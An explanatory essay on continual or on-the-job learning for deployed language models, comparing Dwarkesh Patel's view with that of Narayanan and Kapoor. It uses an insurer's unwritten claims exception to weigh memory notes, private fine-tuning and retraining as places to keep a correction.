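# On-the-job learning and whether deployment makes AI more capable

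## How deployed models learn, and what they fail to retain

On-the-job learning means getting better at a particular job by doing it. A new claims handler at an insurance company arrives with a general education, makes mistakes, hears about them from colleagues, and within a year settles cases that would confuse a newcomer. Companies now use large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, for similar work. But developers train these models before releasing them, and after release nothing that a customer's staff type in changes the model itself.

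People disagree about how much it matters that deployed models fail to retain what they learn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this is a major bottleneck to general intelligence, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, however, expects that developers who just keep scaling up their systems will get something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

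### Training, release and replacement

A language model is a network of artificial neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one influences the other. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs very large amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its output. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes both stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

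After that, the weights do not change. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer may collect user feedback during deployment, but uses it to train a successor, which it tests and releases separately. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* puts the interval between such updates at weeks to months.

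Each model name in Anthropic's catalog refers to one fixed set of weights. Anthropic tells developers that it never changes the weights behind an existing name; improved versions get new names. It then retires old versions, with at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 29, 2025 will retire on November 30, 2026, and Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. A firm that uses the old model for all fourteen months will have the same weights throughout, regardless of what its staff tell the model.

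Developers have reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. New training can damage a model's existing abilities, and it also produces a different file from the one that benchmark reports and certifications refer to, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, adds that customers trust static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. Transformer notes a security problem too: if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily train a model to be racist. The freeze is therefore partly a technical limitation and partly a policy, and a better learning method would remove only some of the reasons for it.

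### An unwritten exception

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to assess claims for water damage. The policy requires customers to report damage within thirty days. A claim arrives eleven weeks after a pipe burst, and the system recommends refusing it. A human reviewer overrules the system because the house is a holiday home and the owner found the damage on the first visit of spring. In such cases, the office has always counted the thirty days from discovery. This practice isn't in any manual, but the experienced reviewers all follow it, and new colleagues learn it by getting it wrong once.

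People often call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that people can recognize a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot explain how.

By that standard the holiday-home exception is only mildly tacit. Nobody has written it down, but the reviewer can state it in one sentence when it comes up. The same reviewer would find it much harder to explain why, of two late claims with identical paperwork, one looks honest and the other does not. Writing about AI in business tends to treat these two kinds of knowledge as the same. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), a profile of a start-up that sells a remedy, describes a company's knowledge of its own exceptions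 as tacit and held in the heads of a few experts. The difference matters in practice because the reviewer can put the exception in a note, but a judgment the reviewer cannot articulate has to reach the system some other way, probably through many examples.

### Four places to keep the correction

The easiest place to keep a correction is the current session. The reviewer types an explanation, which becomes part of the model's input, and the system treats holiday homes correctly for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, which means improvement from material in the input with no change to the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. It is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic now lists a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its current main models, or about a dozen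 novels by Transformer's estimate. The correction helps the reviewer and any claimant whose file comes up in the same session. It is lost when the session closes, and the next morning the system is again liable to refuse a holiday-home owner. Oxford AIGI describes a similar problem in programming, where a coding assistant repeats a mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections.

A memory file, a form of external memory, lasts longer. The system writes a note, such as "for holiday homes, count the thirty days from discovery," and ordinary software stores it outside the model and adds it to the input when a similar claim turns up. Everyone at the insurer whose system reads the file benefits, and the note keeps helping until somebody deletes it or a change in practice makes it wrong. Notes are easy to delete, which Oxford AIGI counts as a safety advantage because nobody yet has a reliable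 way to remove a bad lesson from a model's weights.

Notes of this kind can improve performance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave AI agents 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. The comparison group could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The other agents wrote a short rule after every attempt, and after a failure they also received the correct sequence of actions. With those corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. Each model also did better than its baseline when it read the other's notes, so an insurer could expect some of its notes to remain useful after a change of model.

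The result calls for some caution because Tablan and his co-authors work for the company that makes the memory system, and because their agents met the same tasks again, with corrections that were always right. That is more like the same holiday-home claim coming back than a year of varied casework. Even under these conditions, storing a lesson does not guarantee that a model will find it at the right moment and carry it out. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, 62 stayed unsolved in all four attempts, although the agent had gone through the right answer after its failures.

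The insurer could instead keep its own copy of the weights and train the correction into it, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The correction would then benefit all the insurer's staff but not its competitors. With enough examples, such training might also capture judgment that no reviewer can put in a note. Firms already sell this service. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an openly available model to their work software and retrain it on feedback about its performance. The legal-AI company Harvey reportedly uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. This account comes from the start-up itself and includes no measurements.

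How long a correction lasts in private weights depends first on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new material. Researchers described the effect in small networks more than 35 years ago, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites findings that larger language models forget more. For an insurer, training on a correction can damage the model's old skills, and later training can erase the correction. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) reports a test on one small model in which LoRA training fixed 83.3 percent of the errors it targeted but reduced performance on other abilities by between 17 and 75 percentage points. Another method, which left the original network unchanged, did no measurable harm but fixed only 53.3 percent.

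In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on their own daytime attempts at simulated shopping and customer-service tasks, in some runs for a simulated year. Models that chose their own lessons improved and then got worse. Models that learned from users' reactions were misled by politeness. In the customer-service tasks, customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, and 80 percent of the lessons that one version absorbed were failures for which the customer had thanked it. An insurer's reviewer can see the whole file, so their feedback is far more useful for training than a claimant's thanks. But Kongsilp's set-up also rehearsed only the 150 most recent training examples each night, so an exception that arises four times a year would drop out of training long before it came up again.

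Sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt, matters for rare cases. A human trainee needs to hear about the holiday-home rule only once. If a training method needs several hundred instances to teach a model the same rule, the insurer won't collect enough in a century. A note in a memory file needs only one instance, which is a strong advantage for simple exceptions.

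The last possibility is to change the weights that all customers share. The developer adds the correction to the training data for its next model, and every user of that model could benefit, including rival insurers. The benefit can last beyond one release, because the developer can reuse the data for later models. However, the correction has to wait for the next training cycle, and it may have no effect among so much other text. Other insurers also may not want it, since one that applies its thirty-day rule strictly would consider the holiday-home rule an error.

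Most corrections of this kind are never used for training. By default, Anthropic does not train on business customers' inputs to or outputs from its commercial products unless they send feedback or bug reports or otherwise give permission. The reviewer's remark, typed into a business account, therefore stays inside the insurer unless someone there decides to release it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that private users can choose to let the company train on their chats and coding sessions.

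Continual learning generally means learning from a stream of new experience without losing earlier abilities, but authors disagree about where the learning has to happen. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts any lasting improvement that a deployed system draws from its own experience, whether it is stored in a memory file, revised instructions or the weights. Oxford AIGI reserves the term for changes to the weights, and the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) organizes the field by stages of training. The insurer with a good memory file already has continual learning by Gradient Flow's definition but not by Oxford AIGI's, so two people can agree on every fact about its claims office and still disagree about whether the problem is solved.

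### Use at work and growth in capability

The lack of on-the-job learning may limit what AI can do at work now. For the insurer, whether it does depends on how many of the system's mistakes come from missing local knowledge, rather than weak reasoning or poor access to the firm's records, and on whether notes and private training can supply that knowledge. The insurer could get everything it needs from a memory file that no outsider reads.

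The other question is whether solving the problem would also make models more capable in general through deployment. That would require much more, because lessons learned in one office would have to reach a model that others use and improve its work, on claims or anything else, under different house rules. A system could retain the holiday-home exception perfectly for ten years and be no more capable at any other task.

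The answers bear on a wider argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes organizations make to use it. Many people expect AI to diffuse slowly because firms have to rearrange their work, satisfy regulators and learn what to trust. If developers can make their models more capable without experience from workplaces, slow diffusion delays only the use of AI, and an insurer that waits five years to adopt it will find a much better model available. If broad capability requires that experience, the insurer's delay also deprives the developer of material for the next model, so slow adoption holds back progress itself. Fast adoption would then speed progress through a deployment feedback loop, in which use produces experience, experience improves the model, and the better model is used more. Private copies of the weights would not start this loop,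 however well they worked, as long as the insurer kept both its copy and its corrections to itself.

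## The view that missing on-the-job learning limits AI's usefulness

Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with people in AI who say that today's models would change the economy more than the internet did even if all AI progress stopped. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), an essay on his podcast's website, he argues that large firms have not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of the models, not because the firms' managers are stodgy. Definitions of AGI (artificial general intelligence) vary, but Patel has since used the term for AI that could completely automate about 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

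### Transcripts and saxophones

Patel's evidence is mostly his own experience. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for producing his podcast. He asked models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, find clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which ought to suit a language model because they are short and self-contained, with text as both input and output.

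He was impressed by that score, and he grants that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but he complains that it doesn't improve from there. His human editors became extremely good because they noticed small things, thought about what his audience liked and adjusted how they worked, without anyone having to design a training program for each part of their job. With a model, he could only keep changing the written instructions, which produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in people.

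Patel did find that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the new versions, it began to make good suggestions. It lost this sense of his style when the session ended. Some tools, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, try to extend the session by compressing its history into a summary. But Patel says that after such a summary, Claude Code would often reverse a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to be even less reliable outside software, where less of the work is text.

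Patel compares the problem to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes detailed notes for the next one, who has also never played. He thinks no student would ever play well this way, however good the notes became. The insurance reviewer's sense that a late claim looks honest is similarly hard to teach through notes.

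### The forecasts of June 2025

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel on the podcast that white-collar work would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because the work is so valuable and data about it is easy enough to collect. Patel estimated that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He thought models would do many separate tasks, but firms could not use them as employees because they would not build up context. He gave no calculation for his estimate, and nobody can test it directly because progress did not stop.

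Patel also said he would take an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He would take the same bet that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

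Patel described his uncertainty as very wide. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, but seven years seemed to him long enough to find one, given that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Others expected much faster progress. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

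These forecasts are closer than they look, because people can mean different things by a solution. In December 2025 Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that would count as progress, but he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In June 2026 he described a scenario for the end of 2027 in which a model works alongside someone for a week, gets a thumbs up, and then absorbs what it learned into its weights. That is well before 2032, but it is much less than learning any white-collar job as a person would.

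### The argument about training skills in beforehand

By late 2025, AI companies were spending heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which models train by repeatedly attempting tasks whose results software can check. Other firms had started to supply practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that training all these skills into models beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He reasoned that people do not rehearse every piece of software they might need before they start work.

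He made the same point about robots. A person can learn to operate today's robot hardware by remote control with very little practice and do useful work with it. The hardware is therefore good enough, but robots lack a system that learns as a person does. Without one, developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers, training a skill once and copying it to every user is more efficient than having each copy learn it again. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. His example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification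 is a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel objects that a lab would need one training process for macrophages as they appear on its own slides, another for the next small task, and so on, which would soon stop being worthwhile. He thinks a human assistant is valuable because the lab can just explain what it wants.

Patel applied the same reasoning to diffusion. He wrote that people who say firms always take a long time to adopt new technology are using this as "cope" for missing capabilities. He borrowed an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately. AI that was like a skilled worker should be even easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company could copy a version that had already worked well. Firms hire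 people all the time despite the risk, so Patel concludes that if they do not hire AI in the same way, it must lack some capability.

The comparison shows that current models lack something human workers have, but not that the missing thing is on-the-job learning. An AI that makes careless mistakes in long tasks, or that cannot open the firm's files, would also be harder to employ than a skilled immigrant.

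The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that training on many different tasks might itself teach models to learn quickly. In that case, the training would be neither pointless nor a sign that AGI is far away. One reader raised this possibility on the Dwarkesh Podcast site and proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. Patel's later view is compatible with this possibility. In his June 2026 sketch, a model needs training on checkable tasks to become competent enough to go out and gain experience at all, which is hard to reconcile with calling such training pointless if on-the-job learning is near.

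### Skills that a model cannot practice

Patel made his most specific argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay. People usually explain the rapid progress in mathematics and programming by saying that computers can check the results. Patel thinks it is just as important that a model can attempt the task many times from the same starting point, a condition he calls "grindability."

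Programming meets both conditions. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and have a copy of the model try to add the feature in each one. Automatic tests show which attempts worked. Because every attempt started from the same state, differences in the results come from what the model did, and training can reinforce the actions that led to success.

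Models need so many attempts because they learn little from each one. Patel had discussed this weakness, poor sample efficiency, earlier that month in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026). He doubted that developers had improved it much in training and thought they had mostly supplied more and better data. One of his reasons was that freely available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can easily extract data from a rival's public service but not its training tricks, he wrote, so the short lag suggests that improvements come mostly from data.

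Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites through the screen. The results are often easy to check, such as whether an item was ordered, yet Patel thought progress had been much slower than in programming. He argues that this is because a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, since Amazon will detect and block them. The developer can build copies of Amazon, Gmail and Slack to practice on, but this takes a lot of human work.

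The example gives his argument only modest support. Patel mentions other causes: models see few good examples of screen use in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, which fills the context window quickly. He doesn't say how much each cause contributes or give measurements of how slow progress has been. In June 2025 he compared computer use to language modeling at the time of GPT-2, an early and weak system, but by June 2026 he wrote that it "may soon be solved," because models that program well could build the practice copies themselves. Douglas and Bricken forecast in 2025 that by the end of 2026 an AI would do someone's taxes on request, from collecting receipts to filing the form. That deadline has not yet passed.

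Even if computer use improves in this way, the replayability argument still holds, because Patel is mainly concerned with work that nobody can copy into a data center, such as building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. A lawyer who wins a case after two years cannot argue it a thousand more times to find out which decision mattered. Circumstances also change, so the next case is a different problem. Patel argues that to become good at such work, an AI has to learn from a small amount of ambiguous experience, because no other data exists.

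This conclusion depends on how far skills carry over from one kind of work to another. Perhaps a model that has practiced enough checkable tasks would also plan a lawsuit well, much as general education helps people in jobs that no school teaches. Patel calls this an open empirical question. His evidence against such carryover is Amodei's remark on the podcast that a model may get worse when its inputs are longer than those it trained on. Patel asks why office exercises would prepare a model to found a company if short tasks do not prepare it for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which concerns the length of inputs rather than the kind of work.

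### Sutskever and the eager fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Patel was right to emphasize continual learning. He thinks the term AGI has misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job. Humans don't meet that standard either, he argued, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, a great student who knows little and is eager to start. Its developer would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn through trial and error as part of its deployment.

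While Patel starts with the details a newcomer has to pick up at a workplace, Sutskever starts with generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. He thinks models do this much worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring each turn of the wheel. Evolution might explain part of this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these skills are too recent for us to have evolved for them. Sutskever concludes that humans probably have a better learning method, not just more built-in knowledge.

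If he is right, a larger memory would not be enough, because a model could store every correction and still apply them badly to the next case. He believes a machine learning principle could fix this, but he declined to describe it, so outsiders cannot assess it. His company has raised $3 billion and is pursuing a different technical approach from its competitors', so he has an interest in the view that current methods will "peter out." He expects a system that learns as well as a human in five to twenty years. Patel's date of 2032 is near the early end of that range.

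### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion from a more general argument. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their big world hypothesis from a 2024 paper: in many decision problems, the agent (any system that observes and acts) is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Javed had argued in an earlier talk, summarized by his institute, Amii (2023), that such an agent has too little capacity to represent the best way of acting, even with infinite data.

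A small agent can still do well by devoting its limited capacity to its present surroundings and adjusting when they change. A model with fixed weights has to settle on one compromise for all the places where people will use it. Sutton therefore regards learning during use as a normal part of intelligence. In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said that calling it "continual" learning makes sense only because the field has come to treat learning as a separate phase.

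Sutton and Javed argue that bigger models will not remove the need to learn on the job, because the world grows too, as other people use the same advances in computing to deploy more complex agents. Since two equally large systems cannot fully model each other, Sutton and Javed conclude that no system will ever be large enough to learn everything in advance.

Sutton and Javed are equally doubtful about synthetic data, which is computer-generated training material. Sutton calls relying on it "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed adds that people have to decide which simulated data is good. To train a drone that flies by echolocation, as a bat does, developers would first need experts who know how echolocation works. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation, with good results.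 Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and repair them whenever they failed to match real roads. He would rather have the agent build and correct its own simulator. In saying this, he concedes that simulation works where a task is valuable enough to justify paying the engineers, which may be true of a good deal of office work.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) expressed the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, which is its world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their eight neighbors. The grid can simulate any computer, so it could contain a learning program. However much that program grew, it would occupy only a finite patch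 of the grid, so its world would always be larger than it is.

They then give the agent a goal called interactivity, which rewards behavior that grows more complex but that the agent can still predict from its past experience. Interactivity is based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. In their experiments, they estimate it by measuring how much lower the prediction error is for an agent that keeps learning than for one that has stopped. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

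The result follows largely from the choice of goal, because an agent that has stopped learning can hardly score well on a measure of the benefits of learning. An insurer, by contrast, wants correct decisions on claims, and a fixed model might make these well enough for years if the work changes slowly. The experiments also suggest that keeping current models learning may be difficult. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

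Not all researchers accept the hypothesis that the world is too big. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts it with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different models converge on a shared picture of reality as they become larger and better. If that picture covers most of what matters at work, a fixed model may need only modest local adjustments. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial stake in the question. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, and Sutton mentioned during the interview that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing.

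### How much the argument has to prove

Patel and his allies make a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that AI would be much more valuable if it learned on the job. There is good reason to believe this, since Patel's editors improved in ways his models did not, and notes helped the simulated bank agents described earlier. But those agents' weights never changed, so someone can accept the weaker claim and want better notes rather than models that update their weights.

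The stronger claim is that nothing else can replace human-like on-the-job learning. Patel makes this claim most directly in his audio essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He does not think AIs can do whole jobs as competently as humans if they can only write notes from one session to the next. He says the learner has to accumulate the experience in its own brain at some point, which for a language model means its weights.

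To establish this, he has to rule out notes, very long context windows and broader training beforehand as substitutes. He uses the saxophone example to argue against notes. His argument against long context windows is about memory, since he calculates that one model stores about 35 million times more information per token in context than in training. His case against broader training is the replayability argument, whose main premise he calls an open question. He must also show that changing the weights would work better, for instance by self-distillation or by "dreaming," his name for practice in simulations that the model builds for itself.

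The big world hypothesis implies that an agent should keep adapting but does not determine where the changes have to be stored. A model with fixed weights and a growing file of notes also behaves differently after each new experience. Javed accepts that some learning can stay in the context, but he and Sutton insist that the weights must change too. They want a system that keeps forming new concepts, as language models do in training, and they doubt that a model can do this by reading more text.

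Not all of Patel's own examples support the stronger claim either. When Claude Code undid a hard-won improvement, the reason it lacked could have been written down in a better summary. His taste in transcripts is harder to put into words. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the June 2025 essay that simple additional training would probably solve even that problem, and that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning holds AI back on most useful tasks.

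## The view that AI becomes broadly capable only through use in real organizations

Patel treats models' inability to learn on the job as a defect that a better learning method could repair. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, agree that models lack much of what people learn at work, but doubt any laboratory can supply it. They think AI will have to acquire it through use in real organizations, and that this will take a long time.

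Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy on a similar scale, over decades.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages that move at different speeds. Methods are general techniques, such as large language models. Applications are the products companies build with them. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Wider diffusion is the last stage.

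Narayanan uses software as his example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. A language model is a method, a code editor built around it is an application, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. He can only speculate about the last stage. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote he gave in Seoul in July, he suggests that firms might one day write software for their own teams instead of buying it. He thinks such changes take decades and have not really started.

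A better method does not automatically produce a better application. Social media companies have used increasingly general learning models to recommend posts, yet their recommendation systems still need around a million lines of hand-written code. This example is dated because AI now writes a good deal of code. Narayanan accepts that coding and debugging now take less effort, but he estimates that they make up only about a third of a software engineer's work.

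Later stages also affect earlier ones, because developers learn what is wrong with a product from the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a feedback loop between innovation and diffusion, and they expect it to be as slow for AI as for earlier technologies. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains came some forty years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line.

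The electricity example is better evidence that benefits arrive slowly than that capability grows slowly. In those forty years, people mostly learned how to arrange factories, while the electricity itself had worked from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say their case for slow economic impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so they need another argument to show that capability itself depends on use.

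### Why they think the learning has to happen at work

The argument starts with what AI can learn without customers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. This was possible because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and losing a game does no harm. Language models had another easy source of experience in internet text, but Narayanan writes on one slide that this source is finished: "Now AI needs to learn by doing."

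Much of what an organization knows is tacit, so it isn't in that text. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even less of it exists in a form that a system could learn passively. They may overstate this. A model might well learn from ten years of settled claims that the insurer treats holiday homes differently. It would have more trouble learning why a reviewer distrusted a particular claim, because files seldom record the reason.

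If a system can learn such things only by doing the work, somebody has to run a cycle of attempts, corrections and improvements in every sector. Corrections from a hospital ward won't teach it to settle insurance claims. For more complex tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor think the cycle may have to run separately in different organizations, since another insurer may count the thirty days differently. As an example of the work involved, their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that OpenAI sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on personalized advice about applying pesticides.

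Two things limit how many of these cycles can run at once. Organizations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, and in fields such as healthcare the law may forbid it. Errors can also do serious harm. Self-driving cars, Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, took over two decades because developers could safely expand each round of real driving only so far beyond the last. A badly booked trip is much less serious than a crash, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is serious enough that firms won't simply let an agent learn from its mistakes on real customers.

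They also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the tool could rely on a diagnosis someone else had made. The case explains why hospitals are cautious. It is weaker evidence that AI has to learn through use, because a careful check of the inputs could have caught the problem before hospitals installed it.

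Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, summarized the proposed speed limit in a debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* On this view, developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may be reluctant to act as guinea pigs while the system still fails. The amount of use matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The figures are now old, but if AI learns from use, hours of serious work matter more than the number of people who have tried it.

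### Strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment

Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument further in a November 2025 article with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. These three co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then improves very quickly. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines strong AGI as AI systems that equal or surpass the best humans at learning, adapting, handling unfamiliar situations, working on their own and coordinating with one another. They could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. All the authors agree that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, but they disagree about how likely that is. The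 *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

Those dates reflect a disagreement about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as "a joint property of the system and its environment." They expect it to require a feedback loop with the real world, and the speed of that loop would limit the speed of progress. They don't think a company can develop it in the lab, for instance by making language models larger.

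The idea of a joint property makes sense if capability means being able to get a job done. The same model might settle claims well at an insurer with orderly records and staff who check its decisions, but fail at one where half the files are on paper. *AGI is not a milestone*, an earlier piece by the same authors in AI as Normal Technology, made a related point. It argued that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, but that those effects depend on how we design the environment in which AI operates. On this view, nobody could tell on the day of release whether a system was AGI.

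But the definition in the joint article is mainly about learning and adapting, and we usually think of these as abilities of the learner. A quick trainee would be quick at either insurer, even if the badly organized one taught her less. So the joint-property idea doesn't imply that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also have to show that only learning in the real world can give a system the ability to learn.

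In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks that lie outside the system. In a footnote, which the joint article repeats, they conceded that "our whole thesis might be wrong" and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

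The concession is hard to reconcile with the claim about outside bottlenecks. If better design could do nothing about those bottlenecks, self-improvement would give the authors no reason to doubt their thesis. The concession makes more sense if they accept that enough self-improvement might produce a system that needs much less outside experience. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that companies can achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, but he distinguished very different meanings of the phrase. It could refer to a model that proposes changes to its own design and keeps those that pass automatic tests, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search," or to a system that replaces the creativity of the whole world's research community. Only something closer to the second would seriously threaten his thesis.

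### How this view differs from Patel's

Patel and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor would give much the same account of the afternoon at the insurer, where the system refuses the holiday-home owner because nobody has taught it the office's practice. Patel wants a model that learns the practice from one explanation, and he expects firms to hire such models readily, just as they hire skilled immigrants. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the obstacles would remain even with such a model. In the keynote, Narayanan listed tacit knowledge alongside poor reliability, the work of connecting models to existing systems, and regulation. A model that learned well on the job would clearly help with tacit knowledge and perhaps with reliability, but it would not change regulation.

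Patel and Narayanan also differ about what today's models could do. Patel thought the models would replace only a minority of white-collar workers if progress stopped. Narayanan said in Seoul that the economic potential already exists, and that people will remove the barriers over a couple of decades even if models don't improve.

Narayanan would answer the immigrant comparison with his example of factory owners, who also hoped for a drop-in replacement. But an electric motor could not adjust itself to the building, which weakens the comparison with electricity. Steve Newman makes a similar point in *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts analysis of the essay, checked in draft by the essay's authors. He suggests that defenders of fast progress could call AI uniquely flexible, so that it might adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure them. Still, skilled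 immigrants face institutional limits. For example, a foreign surgeon usually can't operate until a medical board licenses her, however quickly she learns.

Newman also mentions Patel's idea that Google could make a million copies of an AI equal to its best engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." A firm that could do this would have to teach its practices only once, which would remove much of the repeated training inside a large organization. But an insurer's copies would still not have learned its competitors' internal rules.

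### Whether local knowledge makes progress slow

Even if every firm's knowledge is local, AI's capabilities may still grow quickly, because separate learning cycles can run at the same time. If ten thousand firms each need a system to spend six months learning their practices, and all of them start on the same day, they will all finish in six months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that privacy and the harm from errors keep many cycles from running in parallel. Privacy is a weak reason in this case, because an insurer that uses its own corrections to teach its own system doesn't have to share them with other firms. The harm from errors depends on how many the system must make to learn. Firms accept the few mistakes that human trainees make under supervision, but they would not accept a system that had to mishandle ten thousand claims first.

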